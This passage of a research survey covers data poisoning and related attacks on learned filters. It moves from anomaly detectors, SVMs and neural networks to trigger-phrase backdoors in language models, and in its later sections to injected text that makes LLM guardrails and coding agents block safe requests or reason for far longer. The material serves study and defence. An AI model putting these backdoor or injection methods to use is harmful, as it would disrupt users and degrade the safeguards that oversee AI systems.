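A simpler detector keeps a running average of past requests and raises an alarm when a new one is too far from it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives exact results for how far an attacker can shift this average and how much traffic that takes.

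The detector represents each request as a list of numbers and accepts it if its distance from a centre is at most a fixed radius. It adds accepted requests to its training data and recalculates the centre. The attacker wants it to accept a particular attack that lies outside the radius. The best strategy is to send requests that lie exactly on the boundary in the direction of that attack. Each accepted request moves the centre slightly in that direction, so the next one can be a little closer to the attack.

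The effect of each request depends on what the detector does with old data. If it starts with n requests and never discards any, then after i poisoned requests the centre has moved at most

D = ln( 1 + i / n )

where D is the distance in radii. Each new request matters less because the average already contains so many others. If the detector keeps only a fixed number n of requests, the centre moves

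D = i / n

and the attacker makes steady progress. With 1,000 requests to start with, and no honest traffic arriving during the attack, the attacker needs:

| Distance to drag the centre | Poisoned requests if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned requests if the detector keeps 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | About 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | About 147,000 | 5,000 |

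Keeping all the training data makes the detector much harder to move over long distances, but it also prevents the detector from adapting when legitimate traffic changes. The choice matters little over short distances, and the real attacks in the study were all less than 0.2 radii outside the boundary.

A detector with a fixed amount of memory also has to choose which request to discard. Discarding the oldest one or a random one gives the attacker the same steady progress on average. Discarding the stored request most similar to the new one keeps the training data diverse, but Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker still made steady progress, and made it faster when requests had more features. In simulations with many features, this rule was less secure than the simpler ones.

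In tests on real web requests, with 250 requests for training and 20 kinds of attack, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the training data before the detector accepted the attack. In some cases the attacker didn't have to replace any.

### Honest traffic pulls the average back

These attackers controlled all the new traffic. On a real website, legitimate requests keep arriving and pull the average back towards its original position. If the attacker controls a share ν of the traffic, each new request moves the centre outwards by ν/n radii on average, while honest traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two effects balance when

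D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected displacement of the centre, measured in radii, never exceeds the ratio of poisoned to honest data, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with 15% can move it by about 0.18. The Kearns and Li bound has the same form because it depends on the same ratio.

Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 kinds of attack they used. In a simulation of an attack predicted to require 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Even 5% of a busy website's traffic may be expensive to generate, but on a quiet site it could be a few requests an hour.

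The calculation assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest requests. In practice, as the centre moves, some of them fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker makes faster progress. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a limit α on the false-positive rate. If the detector exceeds it, the operator restores an earlier version and temporarily stops the detector from learning. The displacement is then at most

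D = ( ν + α(1 − ν) ) / ( (1 − ν)(1 − α) )

If an attacker controls 10% of the traffic and false positives are limited to 0.5%, the center's expected displacement is at most 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 with no false positives. With a 10% limit, the maximum rises to 0.235 radii. In the web experiments, a 0.5% limit seemed reasonable because it kept the system from raising unnecessary alerts.

Kloft and Laskov studied attackers who want false negatives, but the same bound limits availability attacks that drag the centre away from legitimate traffic. If the centre moves by at most 0.117 radii, any request within 0.88 radii of the original centre is still accepted. The share of legitimate traffic that lies further out depends on the data, and it can be more than half when the data has many features.

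The cap on false positives could help an availability attacker. An attacker who pushes the false-positive rate past 0.5% makes the operator turn off the detector's learning. If legitimate traffic then changes, the detector will raise more false alarms until it resumes learning. The attacker can repeat this whenever the operator turns learning back on.

### Poison that looks ordinary in every feature

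A spam filter may consider thousands of words, and poison is harder to find in data with so many features. Suppose each message has 10,000 independent features, all with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary messages lie about 100 units from the centre, because many small deviations add up (√10,000 = 100). An attacker can put 1% of the messages at the same distance, all in the same direction. No poisoned message is unusually far from the centre, but together they move the mean by 1 unit.

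Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve this. Poison that makes up 1% of the data can shift each median by about 0.013 units, and shifting all 10,000 features by that much moves the centre by about 1.3 units. The median's breakdown point is still 50%, but the possible error below that point grows with the number of features.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) showed how to avoid most of this error in a reasonable computing time. Poisoned points have to be coordinated to move the mean far, and this raises the variance in the attacker's chosen direction, from 1 to about 100 in the example. The algorithm therefore finds the direction with the largest variance, removes points that lie unusually far along it, and repeats until no direction has a suspiciously large variance. For suitable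 data, the remaining error depends on the share of poison but not on the number of features.

The PCA detector accepts high-variance directions as normal, whereas this algorithm treats high variance as a sign of poison. The algorithm requires a rough estimate of how much clean data varies. It would be less suitable for network traffic, where a few legitimate flows are much larger and more variable than the rest.

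*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to training a classifier. It trains the model on all the data, then calculates each example's gradient, which describes how that example would change the model. Poisoned examples have to push the model in a common direction to do much damage, so *Sever* finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the examples that push hardest along it. It then retrains the model and repeats. The five outlier checks that Koh and colleagues defeated mostly examined the messages themselves or how well the model fitted them, rather than their combined effect on the model.

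On the Enron spam collection, the error rate on clean data was 3%. With 1% poison, a classifier trained with *Sever* had an error rate of 7.4%, while other defences had error rates of 13.4% to 20.5%. *Sever* prevented more than half of the additional errors, but the poison still more than doubled the error rate.

These figures again combine false positives and false negatives. If all the remaining errors were false positives, the filter would block about 10% of legitimate mail, the rate at which the Berkeley researchers considered SpamBayes unusable.

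### Guarantees from splitting the training data

An owner can also limit the influence of each training message by training many small filters instead of one large one. Levine and Feizi (2021) developed this approach in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which uses a fixed mathematical rule to assign each training example to one of k groups according to its content. It trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new item.

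Each poisoned example goes into only one group, so it can change only one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the decision is safe against any attacker who adds up to

(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2

examples, rounded down. This holds whatever the examples contain and however well the attacker knows the method. A message with a whole dictionary in it has no more votes to change than a message with one word. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, and it ensures only that the decision stays the same, not that it was correct in the first place.

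Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, they could guarantee at least half of the test decisions against more than 500 added images, or about 0.8% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, they could guarantee the same share against only nine added images, or about 0.02%.

Even this lowered accuracy a lot, because each model had so little data to learn from. The version for CIFAR-10 classified about 70% of clean photographs correctly, while similar models trained on the whole collection can exceed 90%. On MNIST, which is much easier, accuracy was about 93%, compared with about 99% for an ordinary model.

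The method would work poorly against the dictionary attack on a 10,000-message inbox. To withstand 101 attack messages in the worst case, the filter needs at least 203 groups, even if all the models agree. With 250 groups, each model would train on about 40 messages, and at least 227 models would have to vote "ham" for a legitimate message to be safe.

A larger inbox wouldn't help if the attacker still controlled 1% of it. The number of groups must be more than twice the number of poisoned messages, so each group would still have fewer than 50 messages. If the attacker controlled only 0.1%, each group could have nearly 500, which is much more practical.

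The owner could favour legitimate mail by blocking a message only if three quarters of the models vote "spam". Suppose 225 of the 250 models normally classify a legitimate message correctly. To block it, an attacker has to change 101 votes under a simple majority but 163 under the stricter rule. But a spammer whose message normally gets 225 votes for "spam" has to change only 38 to get it delivered, instead of 100. The owner can thus get more protection against availability attacks from the same training data, but only by accepting less protection against integrity attacks.

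Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that, under any defence, if an accurate model needs at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. They proved this in several special cases. If it holds generally, a filter's tolerance for poison depends largely on how few examples it needs. Using altered copies of the training images to help models learn from less data, they doubled the guaranteed tolerance for poison on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

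A more recent guarantee covers a narrower range of attacks but doesn't require splitting the training data, so the network loses no accuracy to splitting. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2025) shows how to calculate whether an attacker who changes a given number of training labels could change a neural network's decision. The calculation is exact only for very wide networks, and it requires solving a combinatorial problem that becomes hard for large training sets. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a dictionary attack, which relies on new messages with correct labels.

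## Does indiscriminate poisoning work on modern models?

A spammer can design a dictionary attack without calculating anything, because SpamBayes scores each word separately and adding a word hardly ever weakens the attack. Newer classifiers combine features in ways that are harder to predict, so the attacker has to work out which poisoned examples would do the most damage. Most research on this problem studies indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's accuracy on all inputs but don't necessarily cause false positives.

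### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses the poison, and then the victim trains on it. Let C be the clean training data, P the poison, and V a separate set of examples on which the attacker estimates the victim's future errors. If L(D, w) is the loss of a model w on data D, the attacker wants to find

max over P of L(V, w\*), where w\* is the model w that minimises L(C + P, w)

The problem has two levels because the attacker must solve the victim's training problem to evaluate any choice of poison. Retraining the model for every possible choice would take far too long, so the attacker needs to know how the trained model would change if the poison changed slightly.

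For a very simple filter, a formula gives the answer. Suppose a filter reduces each message to one number and puts its threshold halfway between the average for ham and the average for spam. The ham averages 2 and the 99 spam messages average 8, so the filter blocks everything above 5. If the attacker adds one spam message with the value x, the threshold becomes

4.96 + x / 200

Lowering x by one unit lowers the threshold by 0.005, so an attacker who wants the filter to block more ham should make x as low as possible. At x = −200 the threshold is 3.96, but if no message can score below 0, the attacker can only lower it to 4.96.

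### Why support vector machines were an easy target

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that balances a wide margin against penalties for training examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. Its training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Correctly classified examples outside the margin do not affect the boundary.

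In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used these properties to solve the two-level problem approximately. When the attacker moves a poisoned example a little, the boundary also moves smoothly, as long as no example enters or leaves the margin. The conditions that define the best boundary must hold both before and after the move, so the attacker can calculate the change by solving a set of linear equations. The attack has four steps:

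1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data and this example.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would most increase the loss on V.
4. Make that change, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Biggio and colleagues tested poisoning on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they illustrate, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack gradually straightened the bottom of a 7 until the digit resembled a 1.

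The attacker knew the training data and chose the poisoned image's label. Biggio and colleagues call the need to control labels an important practical limitation. Their example is spam filtering, where users decide which messages count as spam.

The small training set also made the attack look stronger than it is. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several newer attacks on SVMs trained to distinguish images of 1s from 7s, using a much larger training set. Adding three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones raised the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

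Suya and colleagues consider an attack effective if it adds more error than the share of poison. The 2012 attack passes easily, adding at least 10 percentage points of error with about 1% poison, while the newer attacks on 1s and 7s fail. This test measures how efficiently the attacker uses the poison, so an attack can fail it and still do damage that matters. At Axelsson's installation, one false alarm in 50,000 records is enough to make half the alarms false.

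### Why neural networks are harder

The SVM method fails on neural networks for two reasons. First, their training problem isn't convex, and in practice training stops before it reaches an exact solution, so the equations that describe the solution don't quite hold. Second, the calculation is too large. For a model with p parameters (adjustable numbers), memory use grows with p² and running time with p³. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, would need a table with a trillion entries.

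*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) avoids both difficulties. Its attack replaces full training with a limited number of training steps, then runs those steps backwards to trace how a change in the poisoned example would have affected the result. It recalculates the earlier versions of the model instead of storing them.

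Muñoz-González and colleagues tested poisoning on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. They trained on 100 emails and gave the attacker control of 15% of the training data. The error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. They call a 25% error rate intolerable in several practical settings. But their attacker knew the training data and could flip labels, and a real filter would have learned from far more than 100 emails.

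The attack did much worse on a larger dataset. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested it against a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Adding three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. The attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days.

Mislabelling images did even less damage. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled digits as there were clean ones, the convolutional network lost only 0.07 points of accuracy. Another shortcut is to choose poison that maximises the victim's training loss, which turns the two-level problem into a simpler one where the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the victim tries to lower. This raised the network's accuracy by 0.42 points. Images that are hard to classify can increase the training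 loss, but they don't necessarily make the model worse at classifying other images.

Lu and colleagues' own attack trains a second neural network to produce all the poison at once. It first learns to reproduce ordinary training images, so that its output looks normal. It then learns to alter them to increase the victim's loss on V, accounting for how the altered images will affect the victim's training. The images keep their original labels, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to mislabel them.

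At 3% poison, this attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 98.0%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper network, from 94.9% to 89.4%. The added error exceeded the share of poison only for ResNet-18, but the convolutional network's error rate still more than doubled, from 0.9% to 2.0%. Suya and colleagues note that this relative increase might matter more than the absolute one where security is critical.

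An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of model may achieve almost nothing. Poison designed for the convolutional network also worked on the two simpler MNIST models, but poison designed for logistic regression, a linear method, worsened the neural networks' results by less than 0.3 points.

### Choosing a bad model first

The same researchers did far more damage with a different approach in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They first created a bad model by directly altering the parameters of a good one, then looked for poisoned data that would make training produce that bad model.

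Training settles where the gradients, the pulls that the examples exert on the model, cancel out. If g(D, w) is the average gradient of the data D at the bad model w, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, the attacker needs

g(C, w) + ε × g(P, w) = 0

This is much easier than the two-level problem because w is fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to keep retraining the victim.

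The equation also shows that some bad models are out of reach. In logistic regression, suppose that the clean data pulls the weights of the bad model back towards zero with strength a. One poisoned example can push them outwards with a strength of at most about 0.28, whatever it contains. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ a / 0.28

If a is 0.014, no attack with less than 5% poison can produce that exact model. Ordinary least-squares regression has no such threshold. Like the mean, it has a breakdown point of zero, so a single extreme example can shift the fitted model by any amount.

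For neural networks the threshold is less precise, but the attack still works. The table gives the loss of accuracy at 3% poison:

| Model and data | Accuracy on clean data | Points lost, 2022 attack | Points lost, 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 |
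| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 |

Every loss in the last column is larger than the share of poisoned data. A spam filter that lost 13.7 points of accuracy this way would block another 27% of legitimate mail if half of its mail was legitimate and every new error was a false positive.

The threshold limits which exact models an attacker can produce, but most of the damage is possible well below it. To produce the bad ResNet-18 model exactly, the attacker would need about 1.3 poisoned images for every clean one. That model is 21.7 points less accurate than the original, and 3% poison is enough to lower accuracy by 13.7 points.

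These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The poisoned images could contain pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues restricted the pixel values to the range of the clean data, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 5.9 points instead of 9.6. Adding the defence Sever, which removes examples that push the model hard in a common direction, reduced the loss to 4.4 points. For the small neural network, the restriction and Sever together reduced the loss from 6.1 points to 2.3, which is less than the share of poison. The attacker also had to know the clean training data and the design of the victim's model.

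At 0.8% poison, splitting the training data among many small models reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.8 points to 1.7. But dividing the data into 1,200 parts had already lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.1% to 95.5%, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

The attacks that Suya and colleagues compared did about equally well on any one dataset, but their success varied enormously from one dataset to another. The table shows the best result on a linear SVM at 3% poison, with no defence:

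| Data | Error on clean data | Added error | Gap between classes, in standard deviations | Gap as a share of the room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.9 | 24% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.3 | 23% |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.7 | 33% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.4 | 14% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.1 | 5% |
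| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.2 | 1% |
| Enron email without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.2 | 1% |

Suya and colleagues explain the differences by three properties of the data, measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Poisoning is harder when the centres of the two classes are far apart, when the examples within each class are close together, and when the most extreme examples the attacker may add are not very far from each other. The measurements in the table include only examples that the clean model classifies correctly, which is why the census records can have both a wide gap between the class centres and a high error rate.

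A wide gap helps because many examples lie far from the boundary, so a small shift doesn't change their classification. The room for poison matters for the same reason as in the filter with a single threshold, where a more extreme message moves the threshold further. For linear classifiers, Suya and colleagues proved that the error rate after the best possible attack is at most

loss of the clean model on clean data + ε × ℓ(size)

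where size is the room for poison and ℓ is the greatest loss that one example can cause within it. For an SVM, ℓ(size) is 1 + size. With 3% poison, a size of 4 adds at most 0.15 to the limit, or 15 points of error. A size of 100 adds more than 3, which is no protection at all because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The paper derives the best attack exactly only for a simplified case with one feature and bell-shaped classes. For real datasets, it reports a correlation and says that it hasn't shown causation. In a further experiment that supports its explanation, restricting the poison on Enron with two outlier checks reduced the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%. That is a modest improvement, and attackers can design poison to pass such checks.

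A model's accuracy before an attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoning. Removing the borderline messages from the Enron dataset reduced the error rate without poisoning to 0.2%, but the poisoned classifier did just as badly as it had with those messages included. The classifier for census records already made many mistakes before the attack, and poisoning added few more.

Email was by far the most vulnerable data in the comparison, but most of the neural network experiments used images, so the small losses on MNIST don't show that a neural spam filter would be safe. Such a filter might resist poisoning better than a linear one if it learned features that separate spam and ham more widely. Suya and colleagues suggest better features as a possible defence, although their theory covers only linear models.

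The attacker in these experiments could choose labels, and the added error counts both blocked legitimate email and missed spam, so the Enron result is limited evidence about availability attacks.

### Poisoning a model trained on millions of phones

Experiments can also exaggerate the threat by giving the attacker too large a share of the data. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticize research on federated learning for this. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back an update without sharing the data itself, and the server combines the updates. Google's Gboard keyboard trains its next-word prediction model this way.

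Published attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so that would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker who instead took over other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

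Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who only changes the data on the devices. For one who breaks into them and writes the updates directly, they suggest 0.01%. They tested these shares on three standard datasets with a server that simply averages the updates:

| Data | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of devices with poisoned data | 0.01% of devices with forged updates |
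|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This fits the results for poisoned data, but it fits less well for forged updates, which reduced accuracy by up to 10 points when one device in 10,000 sent them. Their argument that simple defences work is stronger. When the server limited the size of each update, or used another robust way of combining them, attacks from 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. At the time, however, deployed systems used only plain averaging.

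The share of poisoned devices can also understate the share of poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a poisoned device to hold up to 100 times as much data as an average one. At that limit, 0.1% of devices, if poisoned, would supply about 9% of the training examples. Capping the data from each device was a very effective defence against poisoned data.

They still consider indiscriminate attacks a serious threat to companies because a small loss of accuracy is hard to notice. A provider whose model is 80% accurate may never learn that it could have been 85% accurate, and a competitor would benefit. This aim differs from making a filter unusable, since the attack works best if the provider keeps using the damaged model.

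### Failures that need a trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that one kind of attack needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the training set. This matters because large language models learn from so much text that poisoning even a small percentage of it would be impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

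Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked on models of all sizes with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted during the original training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

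The gibberish attack is called a denial-of-service attack, but it isn't indiscriminate. The model is supposed to behave normally unless the trigger appears, and ordinary users have no reason to type it. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same distinction in their taxonomy, classifying attacks that need a specially altered input as integrity attacks and those that cause errors on unaltered inputs as availability attacks.

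The difference also helps explain why a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough for a backdoor attack. The trigger is absent from the clean data, so no clean examples conflict with the poisoned ones. An indiscriminate attack, by contrast, has to change the model's behaviour on inputs that the clean data also covers.

SpamBayes shows the effect in a simple form. Suppose an attacker sends 101 spam messages that contain both an invented word and an ordinary word found in 0.4% of the ham and none of the other spam:

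| Inbox before the attack | Smoothed score of the invented word | Raw score of the ordinary word |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| 250,000 ham and 250,000 spam | 0.995 | 0.09 |

In the larger inbox, the invented word is still a very strong sign of spam, while the ordinary word is again a sign of ham. A language model is far more complicated, but all its evidence about a secret trigger also comes from the attacker.

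An attacker could use a backdoor to deny service to other people by getting the trigger into their inputs, for instance by placing it on web pages that a language model reads for them. Souly and colleagues added the trigger directly to the prompts in their tests, so their results don't show how easy this would be. The attack would affect only inputs that contain the trigger, so it would be closer to a targeted availability attack than an indiscriminate one.

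### Results from 2026

Researchers still study indiscriminate and targeted poisoning separately. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses label flipping to represent attacks on overall accuracy and backdoors to represent targeted attacks. For backdoors, it measures both how often the attack succeeds and how accurate the model is on clean data, because a model can score well on ordinary tests and still contain a backdoor.

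*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes a newer way to degrade a neural network. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a neuron's input becomes negative for every example, the neuron receives no further corrections and stops learning. The attack tries to cause this early in training by choosing which examples the network sees first, without changing any of them. On MNIST, reordering 75 or 100 examples lowered accuracy by about 1 to 1.7 points, and the network continued to learn. An outsider who sends messages to a filter would seldom control the order of its training data. A version that adds poisoned examples doesn't need that control, and its effects were still substantial after five training passes.

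The guardrail experiment by Huang, Chang and colleagues is more relevant to filters than the image experiments are. With 1% poison, the guardrail blocked up to 88% of ordinary requests, far more damage than any of the image experiments produced with 3%. A guardrail, like a spam filter, sorts text into two classes, and an attacker who wants false positives only has to push its decisions in one direction. The image experiments measured errors across ten or more classes, so they may be a poor guide to how easily poison can make a filter block too much.

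## Can a filter be made unusable without touching its training data?

An attacker who can't influence a spam filter's training can do little to make it block other people's mail. The filter classifies each message separately, so sending it more spam doesn't change how it classifies a customer's order. Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2010 that such attackers would use easier methods, such as flooding a network with traffic.

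One hypothetical attack targets an intrusion prevention system that blocks any computer from which an intrusion seems to come. An attacker could forge the address of a legitimate computer, causing the system to block it. But this attack exploits the blocking rule more than the learned part of the system, which correctly detects the intrusion and misidentifies only its source.

Guardrails, the models that screen requests to a language model, weaken the 2010 argument in two ways. First, a single request often combines text from several sources, such as the user's question, a software company's template, and web pages the model has to read. The guardrail gives one verdict on the whole request, so whoever wrote one part can get all of it blocked. Second, guardrails can take a lot of computation to run. SpamBayes combines at most 150 word scores per message, whereas some guardrails write a page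 of analysis before each verdict, and an attacker can make them write much more.

### Getting safe requests blocked

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether adding short pieces of text to safe requests would make guardrails reject them. The requests covered general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The main targets were Vicuna, a chat model trained to refuse unsafe requests itself, and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's openly available guardrail.

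The added text starts as an openly harmful request, which the guardrail would block. A search program then repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of it, favouring versions that are shorter and less similar in meaning to the harmful request but still get safe requests blocked. The result is usually a garbled string of about 20 to 80 characters. If the attacker has a copy of the guardrail, the program can calculate which replacements are most likely to work.

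With such a copy, Zhang and colleagues got these shares of safe requests blocked:

| Model | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random place | Random place, no openly harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% | 88.5% |

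Llama Guard became more vulnerable with each version. Averaged over the study's seven settings, the attack caused the first version to block 76% of safe requests and the third to block 93%. Even when Zhang and colleagues banned a list of obviously harmful words from the attack, text at the end of a request caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.6% of safe requests, so the guardrail wasn't reacting only to those words. Short requests were easier to block than long ones.

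The attack was weaker when the attacker could only send requests and observe the answers. With the attack text at the end, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85% of safe requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 blocked 53% and GPT-4o blocked 16%. Text made for one model did not always work as well on another. Text made for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, but GPT-4o to block only 0.7%.

GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, so it is doubtful that it resisted because it reasons before answering, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The search also worked less well without a copy of the model, so part of the difference may come from the attacker's method. The results are strongest for small guardrails that anyone can download.

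The attacker also needs a way to add text to someone else's requests. Zhang and colleagues mostly imagine an attacker changing a prompt template stored on the user's computer, either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a malicious one. An attacker with that much access could simply make the program crash, so the 2010 argument about easier methods still applies. Adding text instead hides the attack better. A user whose requests come back marked "unsafe" may blame the provider and not think to check the template, although deleting the added text would end the attack.

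Zhang and colleagues tried two defences designed against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. One makes small random changes to each request, because attack strings often stop working when a few characters change. The other adds protective text meant to counteract the attack. At best, these defences reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. But with either defence in place, the guardrails caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones even when there was no attack.

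Attackers can reach agents more easily because an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as clicking links or running programs, reads text from many strangers as it works. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, placed text in the files of software projects that a coding agent was working on. The agent rated the risk of each of its own actions. It rated none as high-risk without the added text, but when the text was present it rated some legitimate actions as medium- or high-risk, which would have blocked them. The attacker needed only the ability to add a file to a project, not access to the user's computer.

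Robots can have the same weakness. An attack called *Semantic-DoS*, described by Gu and colleagues, plays phrases of one to five tokens that sound like safety warnings into a robot's audio channel. The robot came to a complete stop in up to 98.3% of trials. Gu and colleagues don't count this as a latency attack because it doesn't increase the robot's computation. It would be an availability attack in the Berkeley scheme because a safety mechanism stops a harmless activity.

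### Making a guardrail reason for too long

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied attacks that slow guardrails down. An agent has to wait for the guardrail's verdict before each action, so a very slow verdict can be as disruptive as a wrong one. The attacker puts text in something the agent is likely to read, such as a web page or a shared document.

Earlier attacks used puzzles or other long tasks to make language models reason for longer. They have little effect on guardrails, which check a puzzle for danger instead of solving it. When Zhou and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku as a guardrail, six of these attacks lengthened its reasoning by only 11% to 20%. Their own attack made the reasoning almost 28 times as long.

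This attack uses text that resembles the guardrail's own safety checklist. Many guardrails have instructions to go through a list of risks, weigh the evidence for each and give a verdict. When the attacker's text adds headings and categories in the same style, the guardrail treats them as part of its task and works through them too. A search program tried many versions of the text on one open guardrail, TS-Guard-8B, and kept those that produced the longest reasoning.

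The resulting text also worked on seven other models, including ones from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Across all eight, the guardrail's reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long. In many cases the model kept filling in the same headings. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack runs until it reaches the length limit, the size of the increase depends largely on where the operator set that limit.

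Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on working agents:

| Agent | Location of the attacker's text | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping agent | Hidden part of a web page | 28 times the checking time | 131 times |
| Coding agent | A project's README file | 26 times the reasoning tokens | 36 times |
| Several agents sharing a guardrail | Messages between agents | 8 times the checking time | 148 times |

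The largest increases are far from typical, especially for agents that share a guardrail, but even the average increases would make some agents useless. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the coding agent's checks would take about an hour per task instead of 138 seconds. The poisoned file also stays in the project, where it can slow down other developers' agents until someone removes it.

When agents share a guardrail, one attack can affect people whose agents never read the attacker's text. In one test, a single check took more than 12 minutes, other agents waited about two minutes for theirs, and the system completed 23% less work. Gu and colleagues therefore group this attack with others that exhaust shared computing resources. They also warn that a large increase in one model's work doesn't always make a service fail. That depends on how much spare time the system has, whether delays build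 up, and what happens when an answer arrives late.

The usual filters missed the attack. A classifier trained to detect malicious instructions scored the text below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for familiar attacks. The text is fluent, so a filter for strange wording wouldn't catch it, and it resembles legitimate safety guidance, so banning certain words wouldn't help much.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable guardrails are more vulnerable because they follow the false checklist more closely. Their results only partly support this. TS-Guard-8B, a small model, had one of the largest increases, and GPT-4o mini slowed down more in the web test than DeepSeek-R1, a larger model built for reasoning. The Claude and GPT models tested as guardrails date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how those companies' current models would respond.

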